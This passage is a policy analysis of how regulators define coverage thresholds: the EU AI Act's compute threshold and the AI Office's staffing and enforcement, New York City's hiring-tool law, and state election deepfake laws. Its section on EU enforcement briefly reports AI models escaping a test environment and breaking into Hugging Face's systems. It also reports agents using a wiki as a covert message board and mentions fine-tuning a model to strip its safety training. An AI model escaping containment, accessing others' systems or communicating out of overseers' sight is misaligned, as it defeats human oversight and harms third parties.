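Article 51(3) instructs the Commission to amend the threshold by "delegated act", a binding rule that the Commission adopts under a power in an EU law. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators this way. The procedure is in Article 97 and the EU treaties:

1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts from each member state. It normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
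2. The Commission adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and to the Council, where the member states' governments vote.
3. Each of them has three months to object and can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. One objection kills the act, but neither body can amend it.
4. If nobody objects, the act takes effect. It can do so sooner if both bodies tell the Commission that they will not object.

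Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power. It lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

Once the Commission has a draft, these steps could take four to seven months. That is much faster than the four years GAO found for significant American rules, although GAO's figure includes the time agencies spent preparing proposals. The veto probably makes the Commission cautious, but constrains it little if most governments already want the change.

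The Commission does not appear to have used its power to amend the threshold by early December 2026. Its *Article 51* page, which follows the text in force on 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25, and no later amendment has come to light. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from February listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

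Lawmakers have meanwhile amended the Act without changing the 10^25 figure. The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, and by July 2026 Parliament and the Council had adopted them as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts on the overlap between the rules for high-risk AI and older product-safety laws. Article 51(3) of the Act, by contrast, sets no deadline for changing the threshold and requires a change only "when necessary".

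It is clearer in Europe than in California that any change to the threshold should be upward. Under Article 51(3), the thresholds should "reflect the state of the art", and the Commission has said that the figure should continue to single out the most advanced models. On the growth forecast that California's legislators received, a figure that marked the frontier in 2023 would have to be near 10^27 today. Because the EU's figure has not changed, its presumption now covers many models well behind the leaders.

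### What the guidelines settled instead

The Commission made its most detailed decisions about coverage in guidelines published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. A small company would struggle to apply that definition, so the guidelines offer an indicator. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

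The 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models comes from a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, that treats models with at least a billion parameters and a lot of training data as general. Training such a model typically takes about 10^23 operations. The indicator does not apply when it clearly misclassifies a model. For example, a model that used 10^24 operations but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* (2025) reports that Epoch had identified at least 201 models at the 10^23 level and another 126 that might reach it.

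The Commission's draft had proposed 10^22, a tenth of the final figure, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) sets out. According to the final guidelines, the Commission raised the figure because several of the small models that had supported the lower one came from universities and non-profit research groups, and it decided these models were not typical of those the Act should cover. The Commission opened the consultation on 22 April 2025 and published the final text 87 days later. It also took advice from a pool of experts at its Joint Research Centre and presented a draft to the member states.

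Like American guidance, the guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and few small developers would go to court over an indicator that is easy to apply.

The guidelines also settle when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it, which the Act leaves open. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

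A company that fine-tunes a model can acquire a provider's duties because it doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the systemic-risk threshold, and a second company fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24. The indicative limit for becoming a provider is a third of the original compute, or 3 × 10^24, so the second company takes on no duties as a provider. If it has no way to learn or estimate the original figure, its limit is instead a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The same fine-tuning uses about sixty times that amount, so the company becomes a provider and has to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the data it added.

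The draft guidelines would have added the two amounts together, according to *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the company would have become responsible for a model with systemic risk. The Commission dropped that rule.

The one-third rule rarely applies at present. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Office, when drafting the guidelines, assumed that no existing modification was large enough to make anyone the provider of a systemic-risk model. The rule also measures how much compute a change uses rather than how dangerous it is. Someone who fine-tunes a model to ignore its safety training needs only a tiny fraction of the original compute, so the rule would not make that person a provider. The guidelines say that a modifier should become a provider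 if the change in capabilities or systemic risk is significant, so the Commission could depart from the rule in such a case.

An annex defines what counts as training compute. A developer that generates synthetic training data must count the compute used for all of it, including discarded samples, unless the data are publicly accessible. It can exclude the compute used for failed experiments, for safety tests and, in distillation, for training the larger parent model. Excluding the parent model's compute leaves much the same gap for distilled models as California's definition does.

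### How many people the Office has

Published staff counts for the Office range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they cover different groups of people. The highest count, for the whole Office, comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, she told Parliament that it employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. Most of those in the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The total also includes people who promote AI research and its use by European companies, who would have little to do with a threshold.

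Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, published around the start of enforcement in August 2026, reports that the two units doing most of the work on models had 71 people between them. One unit handles regulation and compliance, and the other handles the risks of the most advanced models. The Commission expected to add about 40 posts across both during 2027, for a total of roughly 110.

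The lowest figure is for the unit that evaluates models, which *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put at 36 people in late July. This is presumably the same safety unit that Virkkunen had said had over 40. Staff may have left, or one count may have included temporary staff or unfilled posts, but the difference is too small to matter much. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report from late September that again gives about 40.

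Every staff count is lower than critics have asked for. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units together needed at least 200 people, almost three times as many as they had in August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

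The Office has had trouble recruiting. In autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn seven figures. The Commission hires only EU citizens and tries to balance nationalities. Appointments can take several months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The Office attracted several well-qualified researchers, including one from Google and one from the UK's AI Security Institute, but at least two staff left for that institute in 2025.

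The British institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, and it could hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. It began with £100 million, more than twice the EU Office's €46.5 million. It has no law to enforce, so it can concentrate on research. Some of the EU Office's staff work on guidelines, complaints and legal procedure, so comparing total staff numbers makes the Office look better equipped for testing than it is.

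Outside experts make up part of the shortfall. The Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before August 2026, and has made the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate its chief scientific adviser. Applications for that post closed in December 2024, but it was still empty the following autumn. The Office can appoint panel members to evaluate a model, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has its own technical staff. However, Christoph warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. The Office also has to compete for them with the companies and the British institute.

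### Since enforcement began

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies received one, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), and most had not already been talking to the Office informally. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. A false or incomplete answer can lead to a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

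In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about AI agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. ENISA gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and began testing both. When a journalist asked about the incidents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models.

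The AI Office's public record so far consists of requests, tests and warnings, with no reported fine or recall. This fits its announced approach, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The summer's most serious incident exposed a gap in the definition that changing the threshold would not close. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the breach from a company blog post. According to Uuk's summary of the New York Times report, it was unclear whether the Act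 covered the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend thresholds but not that exclusion, so closing the gap would take either a generous interpretation of the Act or new legislation.

### Industry and the code of practice

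Companies whose models meet the definition have heavier duties, and a code of practice largely determines what those duties involve. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta had not signed by May 2026. Under the Act, formal technical standards would eventually replace the code, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), which the service keeps up to date. The code is therefore likely to remain the working standard for some time.

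The Act gave industry a prominent place in drafting the code of practice. Under Article 56, the Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models to help draw up a code, while civil society groups, academics and other experts "may support the process". This is a sensible way for an understaffed office to learn what companies can do, but it also lets those companies help write the rules they will follow.

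The industry submission on the draft guidelines shows what one participant wanted from both documents. Under a draft of the code, a modified model could skip some safety work if it scored no higher than the original on all of a set of leading benchmarks. The submission asked for a majority of benchmark categories to be enough. It also asked for extra time to implement the code. Its requests about the guidelines are easier to check against the final text:

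| Request | What the Commission did |
|---|---|
| Raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26, ideally before August 2025 | Left it at 10^25 |
| Offer capability tests as an alternative to compute | Kept compute, and said it may consider benchmarks later |
| Stop adding the original and modification compute together | Dropped the rule |
| Leave out compute used to generate artificial data | Counted it, except for publicly accessible data |
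| Accept robust estimates of compute | Accepted any method accurate to within 30 percent |

Industry won some of its requests but lost the most important one. The successful requests had good arguments behind them. Under the rule the Commission dropped, a small company that made a minor change to a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP could have taken on the duties of a leading laboratory. Corrections like this do not show that industry captured the regulator, but one submission cannot show how much influence companies had in meetings.

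In its account of the guidelines, the Commission credits the public consultation, the member states and the expert pool but does not respond to individual submissions, so outsiders cannot trace a particular change to a particular argument. A fuller explanation would have been useful, because the Office also encourages close informal cooperation with companies while they train their models. Wagner's warning about officials who settle technical disputes before the formal process starts applies to these contacts too.

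### Does the design suit a young office?

The presumption suits an office with few engineers. The developer estimates its own compute, notifies the Commission and has to prove that an exception applies, so the Office needs staff only for the doubtful cases. If the Office does nothing, the presumption still applies. Notification also gives the Commission compute figures, whereas California's Department of Technology has to rely on public estimates. The Office can ask follow-up questions, and developers can be fined for false answers.

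The EU legislature also left more room for correction than Congress did with MTOPS. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, supplement it with benchmarks, and designate a dangerous model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with little compute. In principle, these powers address the main weaknesses of a fixed compute threshold.

In practice, the threshold has stayed fixed, as if only the legislature could change it. More than two years after the Act came into force, the Commission has not updated the number, and the earlier drift example favoured an agency only if it made updates more often than the legislature would. Lack of staff is at most part of the reason. Multiplying a figure by ten takes far less technical work than writing the guidelines did, and the Commission finished those in under three months. It may have wanted better evidence, or feared that raising the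 number would look like a concession to American companies in a year when AI agents were breaking into other people's systems.

An outdated threshold also creates more work for the Office than it saves. Each company with a model above 10^25 but well behind the leaders can try to rebut the presumption, and the Office must then assess the model and write a reasoned decision. One delegated act updating the threshold would settle all those cases. Companies that do not contest the classification will carry out safety work meant for more advanced models, and the Office will have to supervise them with the same 71 people.

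One argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25 is predictability. Companies plan training runs months ahead, and a threshold that moved every year would be hard to follow. A weaker argument is that a threshold meant to catch dangerous abilities should not rise as training methods improve. The Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, so the Commission would have to ask Parliament and the Council to change the test before it could make that argument.

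A mandatory review every two years, like the one Congress required for "legacy" chips, would keep most of that predictability. The Commission would have to publish its reasons even if it left the threshold unchanged, and companies and critics would know when to submit evidence. The Omnibus shows that lawmakers are willing to give the Commission a deadline for a delegated act. Designation is harder to schedule because it depends on people who can judge a model's abilities, so the new posts in 2027 and the scientific panel matter more for designation than for the threshold.

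## New York City's definition of an automated hiring tool

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores résumés or ranks applicants. Whether the law covers a particular tool depends partly on how heavily an employer relies on the tool. The law sets no numerical threshold like the European one for compute, which a developer can check against its own records. An employer may use a covered tool in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

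The audit compares the tool's results for people of different sexes and races. If it passes 48 percent of the men who apply and 47 percent of the women, the women's "impact ratio" is 47 divided by 48, or 0.98. Under a common rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

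The City Council left the details and the enforcement to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an agency that mainly handles consumer and workplace complaints.

### The Council's words and the first draft

The New York City Council's broad definition starts with any "computational process" derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence that issues a score, classification or recommendation. The law covers the process if employers use it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The New York City Administrative Code then excludes tools, such as junk email filters, that do not "automate, support, substantially assist or replace" such decisions and do not materially affect people. The word "support" appears only in the exclusion. It is therefore unclear whether the law covers software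 that supports a decision without substantially assisting it, and someone had to decide how much assistance is substantial.

The department published its first draft of the rule on 23 September 2022, only about three months before the law was due to take effect on 1 January 2023. Its *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) explains that the rule was not on that year's regulatory agenda because the department had not contemplated it when it published the agenda. The department relied on its general rulemaking powers. The city's Law Department certified that the draft was lawful and, as far as practicable, "narrowly drawn", and the Mayor's Office of Operations certified that it was in plain language and kept compliance costs down. Neither certificate addressed whether the technical definitions were right.

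The draft gave "substantially assist or replace" three meanings. An employer uses a tool in the covered way if it:

1. relies "solely" on the tool's output, with no other factors considered;
2. uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other; or
3. uses the output to "overrule or modify conclusions derived from other factors", including human decisions.

The department also defined the technology by three conditions. The software had to predict something about a candidate or sort candidates into groups. A computer had to choose, at least in part, the inputs and how much each one counts. Finally, someone had to have refined the software "through cross-validation or by using training and testing data". Cross-validation means fitting a model to one part of the data, checking it on the rest, and repeating this with different splits.

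The second condition mattered to companies that sell ordinary tests. One of them, Criteria Corp., complained that the law could cover a maths test for accountants, because even adding up the right answers is an algorithm. Under the draft, a test that gives one point for each right answer should fall outside the law, since no computer chose the questions or the points.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-rights group, argued in a letter in the department's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2022) that the three-part test was much narrower than the Council's wording. CDT pointed out that a tool with 40 percent of the weight would not be covered if one other factor weighed as much or more, while a tool with 15 percent could be covered if the rest were split among smaller factors, such as six of about 14 percent each. The New York Civil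 Liberties Union added, in a comment on the city's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) docket, that an employer could use two automated tools with equal weight and neither would be covered.

### Who asked for the changes

BSA, a trade association for business-software companies, asked the department to delete "or modify" from the third part of the test. It argued that "substantially assist or replace" set a relatively high threshold and that tools that merely contribute to or modify a decision fell below it. BSA's members include Workday, which sells human-resources software.

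The department's second *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), published that December, removed the two words. The department said it had modified the definition "to ensure it is focused". BSA (2023) welcomed the change. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) called it "a loophole that could swallow the law", because an employer could call a tool's outputs recommendations and have staff rubber-stamp them.

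The December draft also followed a request from Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers. Seyfarth's *Comments Regarding Proposed Rules to the Use of Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) asked the department to confirm that the law did not cover software that searches résumé databases for people who have not applied for the job. It suggested replacing "individuals" in the audit rules with "candidates for employment", a term the department had limited to people who have applied for a specific position. The department did so and narrowed its definition of "screen" in the same way. CDT had asked for broader coverage that would include software that determines who sees a job advertisement.

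The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the department to delete the second and third parts of the test, according to the department's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023). That would have left only tools on which an employer relies exclusively. The department refused. It also ignored NYU Langone Health's request to exempt hospitals. The health system had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year.

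The critics had their main success with the technical definition. Its condition about cross-validation and testing data would have exempted a vendor that never tested its software properly, while a more careful competitor would have had to undergo an audit. Oswald (2023), a psychologist at Rice University, raised this point in a comment on the December draft. JD Supra reports that many speakers at the January hearing also called the definition a loophole. In its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the research institute Data & Society said that the definition showed a misunderstanding of how bias arises in machine learning. It explained that most hiring tools learn from highly structured résumé data and depend on human choices in building the model, both of which can introduce bias.

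The department dropped the condition in April 2023. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) says the department changed the technical definition "to expand its scope". The department also added a sentence to one of its examples, stating that an employer needs an audit even if it uses the tool only for early résumé screening. Data & Society had objected that most tools are used at this stage, to pick a pool of applicants from which people make the final choice.

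The first draft contained another technical mistake, in its method for calculating bias. For tools that score people, the department proposed dividing one group's average score by the highest group's average. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, pointed out that this ratio ignores the spread of scores, although the same gap means far more when scores are tightly bunched. If two groups average 50 and 44, the ratio is 0.88 whether the standard deviation is 24 points or 6, but the groups differ by a quarter of a standard deviation in the first case and a whole one in the second. In December the department switched to comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. A department with its own statisticians would probably have caught the mistake before publication, but public comment led to a correction within three months.

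The department never explained why it turned down particular requests. Its notices describe each change in a phrase or so and attribute the changes to "various issues raised in the comments". Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who had taken part in the debate before the Council passed the law, told the department that vendors, employers and would-be auditors had dominated the discussion and job seekers were missing from it. The deletion of "or modify" fits that complaint but is far from proving capture, since the department may have found BSA's reading of "substantially" persuasive.

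### A résumé score and an interview

Suppose an employer buys software that scores every résumé from 0 to 100, and also interviews some or all of the applicants. The table applies each version of the definition to different uses of that score. The column for the Council's words is a judgement about their ordinary meaning and isn't based on a court ruling or official interpretation.

| How the employer uses the score | Council's words, 2021 | September 2022 draft | December 2022 draft | Final rule, April 2023 |
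|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the top scorers get an interview | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The same, but the developer never tested the software on separate data | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| The score counts for 40 percent and two interviews for 30 percent each | Probably covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The score counts for 40 percent and one interview for 60 percent | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
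| An interviewer adjusts a rating slightly after seeing the score | Probably covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A recruiter uses the score to find people who have not applied | Unclear | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The software has the same influence in the third and fourth rows, which differ only in whether the employer treats its two interviews as two criteria or averages them into one. The rule does not define "criterion", so an employer can avoid an audit by changing how its spreadsheet counts the interviews.

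Many employers use no spreadsheet, and a recruiter reads the résumé, sees the score, and decides whom to call. There are then no weights to compare, so the second part of the test has no clear answer. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted in January 2023 that employers would describe every use of such software as part of a "holistic inquiry" in which no factor outweighs the others. BABL AI (2022), a company that audits algorithms, had already described the argument that a tool does not overrule or modify a recruiter's decision because recruiters also consider other things, and said a careful assessment was needed to determine whether this was true. Proskauer's *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law*, a law firm's note on the first draft, concluded that the law probably did not cover a tool unless its output was the only factor or the most significant one.

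BSA also asked for clarification on whether a company whose staff can override a score must keep evidence that its tool falls outside the law. The draft did not mention such a duty, so BSA read the draft as imposing none. The final rule's audit and publication provisions apply only to employers that use a covered tool, and they do not require employers to record why a tool is not covered.

### What employers published

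The rule took effect on 5 July 2023, according to the city's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* docket, after the department postponed enforcement twice. About five months later, 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and checked 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 employers (about 5 percent) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3 percent) had posted a notice to candidates.

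These figures are low for a city where large employers commonly use such software, but they do not show how many employers broke the law. Any of the other 373 employers might use no automated tool, have concluded that its tool was outside the definition, still be looking for an auditor, have hidden its audit somewhere the students did not look, or be ignoring the law. Employers may send the notice by email or post, so the count of notices is probably too low. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit or notice cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law. They attribute it to employers' discretion to decide whether the law covers them and the lack of any formal way for others to challenge that decision.

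Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, vendors may adjust them to reach that familiar figure, or employers with bad results may not publish them. A single violation that continues all year costs at most $547,500, at $1,500 a day, while a discrimination case can cost much more. Publishing a poor ratio gives potential plaintiffs evidence that they would otherwise struggle to obtain. For some employers, it is cheaper to decide that the law does not apply, and the published audits would then come mostly from employers with good results.

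The definition makes these explanations harder to tell apart. Two employers can buy the same vendor's model and have different duties because one gives its score more weight. Job seekers and researchers cannot see how much weight each employer gives the score. A compute threshold has its faults, but outsiders can at least estimate a model's training compute and argue about it.

### The Comptroller's audit

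In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits city as well as state agencies, published an audit of how the department had enforced the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's office judged the enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of companies' compliance.

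The auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports these figures and says the audit made 13 recommendations. The auditors called the violations potential, and one company can account for several, so the figures do not mean that more than half of the 32 broke the law. But the auditors and the department used the same definition, so the difference between 17 and one reflects how carefully each of them checked and cannot be due to the definition.

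Inspecting companies for violations works best when the companies disclose something. In a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office says the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or did not post audits, and that applicants often don't know a tool is screening them. This lack of awareness undermines a system that depends on complaints. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, and its researchers knew of no complaint to the department when it was published. The employers' guide, by contrast, describes the audit's recommendations as a push towards proactive enforcement, which suggests the auditors thought the department could do more with its existing powers.

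The city responded to the audit by promising improvements, according to the title of DCI Consulting's account. DLA Piper told employers in January 2026 to expect closer scrutiny. The Council's Local Law 25 of 2026, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), orders research into how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees.

The city has a separate Office of Technology and Innovation, which could in principle lend the department engineers. But the office has its own disclosure problem, because the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). State auditors reported in August 2026 on how the city governs its own use of AI. The office's spokesman, Ray Legendre, said that it was reviewing the recommendations and that its annual report in March had listed a record number of tools. Its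 engineers could help the department judge whether a score drives a decision, but they would be less help in finding out which employers use such scores.

### Three causes of few audits

The narrow definition, weak enforcement and employers' freedom to assess themselves have each reduced the number of published audits, but no study has measured how much each contributes. The effect of the definition is the hardest to measure. The text of the rule and law firms' advice show that some influential tools fall outside it. Data & Society suspected that most job seekers scored by software would have no protection, but nobody has counted how many employers use weightings that fall outside the definition, such as 40 percent for a résumé score and 60 percent for an interview.

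The evidence is clearest for weak enforcement, because the auditors' comparison held the definition constant. Weak enforcement is also the cause least due to a lack of technical knowledge. A reviewer does not need to understand machine learning to check the requirements visible from outside, such as whether a company has posted an audit less than a year old and included the ratios for every group.

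The other two remedies are limited because employers can assess themselves. If the department adopted CDT's wording and covered any tool that is "an important or significant factor in an employment decision", the law would probably cover the fourth and fifth rows of the table. But employers would still decide privately whether their tool was important, using a vaguer test. Seyfarth had already complained that the narrower draft left employers guessing.

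Data & Society's proposal to cover any use of algorithmic scoring would be easier to apply, because an employer would only have to know whether its software scores people. But it would also require audits of employers who barely look at the score. A court might find that it goes beyond the word "substantially" in the Council's law, so it would be safer for the Council to amend the law.

A filing requirement, like the EU's for developers above its compute threshold, would directly address the self-assessment problem. New York's department receives no such filings and keeps no central register of audits. It could require employers that use scoring software to submit either their audit or a short statement of how they use the score and why the law does not cover it. The department would then have a list to check, and a false statement would be easier to punish than silence. The general rulemaking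 powers behind the existing rule might not allow this, in which case the Council would have to act.

In its 2022 comment, HireVue, which sells interviewing software, proposed instead that vendors, who build the tools and know how they work, be responsible for providing independent audits. Two employers with the same software would then have the same audit, and neither would gain by rearranging its criteria. However, *Null Compliance* explains that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere.

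The department's limited technical capacity affected the drafting more than the outcome. It removed both of its clear technical errors, the testing condition and the average scores, in response to comments. It went from first draft to final rule in a little over six months, which is quick compared with the federal rules in GAO's sample. The more consequential choices, "weighted more than any other criterion" and the deletion of "or modify", were policy decisions about how many employers to burden, and having more engineers would not necessarily have changed them.

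Technical knowledge may matter more now that language models can assess applicants without scoring them. The latest text in the rule's docket, from April 2023, covers only tools that produce a prediction or a classification, and gives scores, tags, recommendations and rankings as examples. A language model can write a paragraph about each applicant, praising some and passing over others' strengths, without giving a score or recommending anyone. A recruiter who reads only these paragraphs relies on software as much as one who reads only scores. The rule does not specify whether a flattering paragraph counts as a classification, and the bias audit has no obvious way to measure one because it needs a score or a selection to count.

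## Election boards, deepfakes and voting machines

State election boards in the United States supervise elections and, in many states, campaign finance. Some now also deal with deepfakes, which are realistic images or recordings of things that never happened. A board that receives a complaint about a fake campaign video may have a few days before the vote, whereas New York City's consumer department took six months to settle what counts as an automated hiring tool. Federal law gives the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) an older technical job, setting standards for voting machines, and Congress gave it a standing committee of specialists to help. The deepfake laws in New York and Maryland give those states' election boards no such help.

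### Who defines a deepfake

By June 2026, 31 states had election deepfake laws, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count in Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). California and Texas passed the first in 2019, and most of the others date from 2024 or later. Twenty-eight states require a disclosure, usually a label identifying the material as made or altered with AI. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban certain deepfakes even with a label. A federal statute defines a "digital forgery", but only for intimate images.

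Someone other than an election board often applies these laws. In Louisiana, local district attorneys decide whether to prosecute over an unlabelled advertisement, and the state's board of ethics fines people whose campaign calls imitate a public figure's voice without disclosing it. In New York, the candidate whose face or voice appears in a deepfake can sue.

New York's legislature wrote its definition into the 2024 state budget. "Materially deceptive media" can be an image, video, audio, text or any other "technological representation of speech or conduct". It must meet three conditions:

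- it "exhibits a high level of authenticity or convincing appearance", in the words that a 2026 bill in the New York State Legislature reprints, so that a reasonable person could not tell it from reality by sight or sound;
- it shows something that did not happen, or significantly alters something that did;
- somebody made it with software, AI or other technological means.

Anyone who knowingly distributes a political message containing such media must label it "This video has been manipulated", or the equivalent for an image or a recording. Satire and parody are exempt.

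The legislature gave the State Board of Elections no role in writing this definition, although it delegates others. A nearby provision, *N.Y. Election Law Section 14-107-B*, requires the board to define "online platform" by regulation. The legislature has also been quick to revise its own work on deepfakes. A senator introduced changes to the disclosure rules in May 2024, in the New York State Senate's *NY S09678* (2024), and the legislature amended the rules that year.

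### A cartoon with real voices

The 2026 New York governor's race tested the definition. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate, posted an AI-generated cartoon in the style of *South Park* that showed Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani at an angry town hall. City & State's *Hochul said what???* (2026) reports that the voices sounded like the two politicians, who had never said those words, and that the original post had no disclaimer.

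Nobody would mistake the drawings for reality, but the definition covers audio as well as images, so the soundtrack might qualify on its own. Blakeman's campaign called the video satire, which the law exempts. After the magazine asked, the campaign added a "Made with AI" tag to the post, but not to the video itself, where the law requires it. Sarah Steiner, an election lawyer, told the magazine that a campaign cannot simply call something parody, and that an average viewer could take the voices for genuine recordings. No court had yet interpreted the provision.

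In August the state Democratic chair, Jay Jacobs, filed a complaint with the State Board of Elections about Blakeman's advertisements. *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Newsday had counted at least 17 videos that appeared to contain AI-generated material between January and mid-July. Many had a disclosure at the end, but some did not. Jacobs urged the board to withhold public matching funds from the campaign while it broke the law. A board spokesperson declined to comment.

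The law's stated remedy is a lawsuit by the candidate depicted, according to the text reprinted in a July 2026 bill from the New York State Assembly (2026). The candidate can ask a judge to stop distribution and must prove the case by "clear and convincing evidence". Courts must put such cases ahead of others and grant early relief if the candidate will probably win and a remedy is possible before the vote. The bill would replace the labelling duty with a ban and add fines of up to $10,000 per offence plus three times the amount spent on the material. The board would receive the fines and pass them on to local boards, but it would still have no power to interpret the definition.

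One clear advantage of keeping the board out of these disputes is that New York's four commissioners, two from each major party, would otherwise have to agree across party lines that one party's nominee for governor had deceived voters. These laws regulate politicians, including the legislators who write them, so the regulated "industry" has influence under either arrangement.

### Maryland's two definitions

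Maryland's State Board of Elections defined "deep fake" four years before the legislature did. Jared DeMarinis, a staff member, proposed the definition in December 2021 in the board's *Authority Line Requirements; Electronic Media* (2021), and it took effect in July 2022. Under *Maryland Regulations § 33.13.07.02 Requirements*, a "deep fake" is audio or video that "appears to constitute a true recording" of an action, sound, voice or image. The event must not have happened "in the manner presented by the recording", and someone must have used computer software to make the recording look or sound authentic.

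A political committee that uses a deep fake in campaign material must state at the beginning and end of the fake portion that it is not a true recording. The Maryland State Board of Elections also drafted a companion rule, *Prohibited Acts*, that would extend the requirement to anyone who uses a deep fake within 90 days of an election to influence people's decisions about voting.

The board had no express delegation for this. It relied on more general powers and on *Maryland Statutes § 13-404 Regulations governing electronic media*, which requires it to regulate campaign material in electronic media and to define "publication" and "distribution". *Loper Bright* concerns how federal courts read federal statutes, so it would not decide a challenge in Maryland's courts, but a campaign could still argue that the power to define "publication" does not include defining "deep fake".

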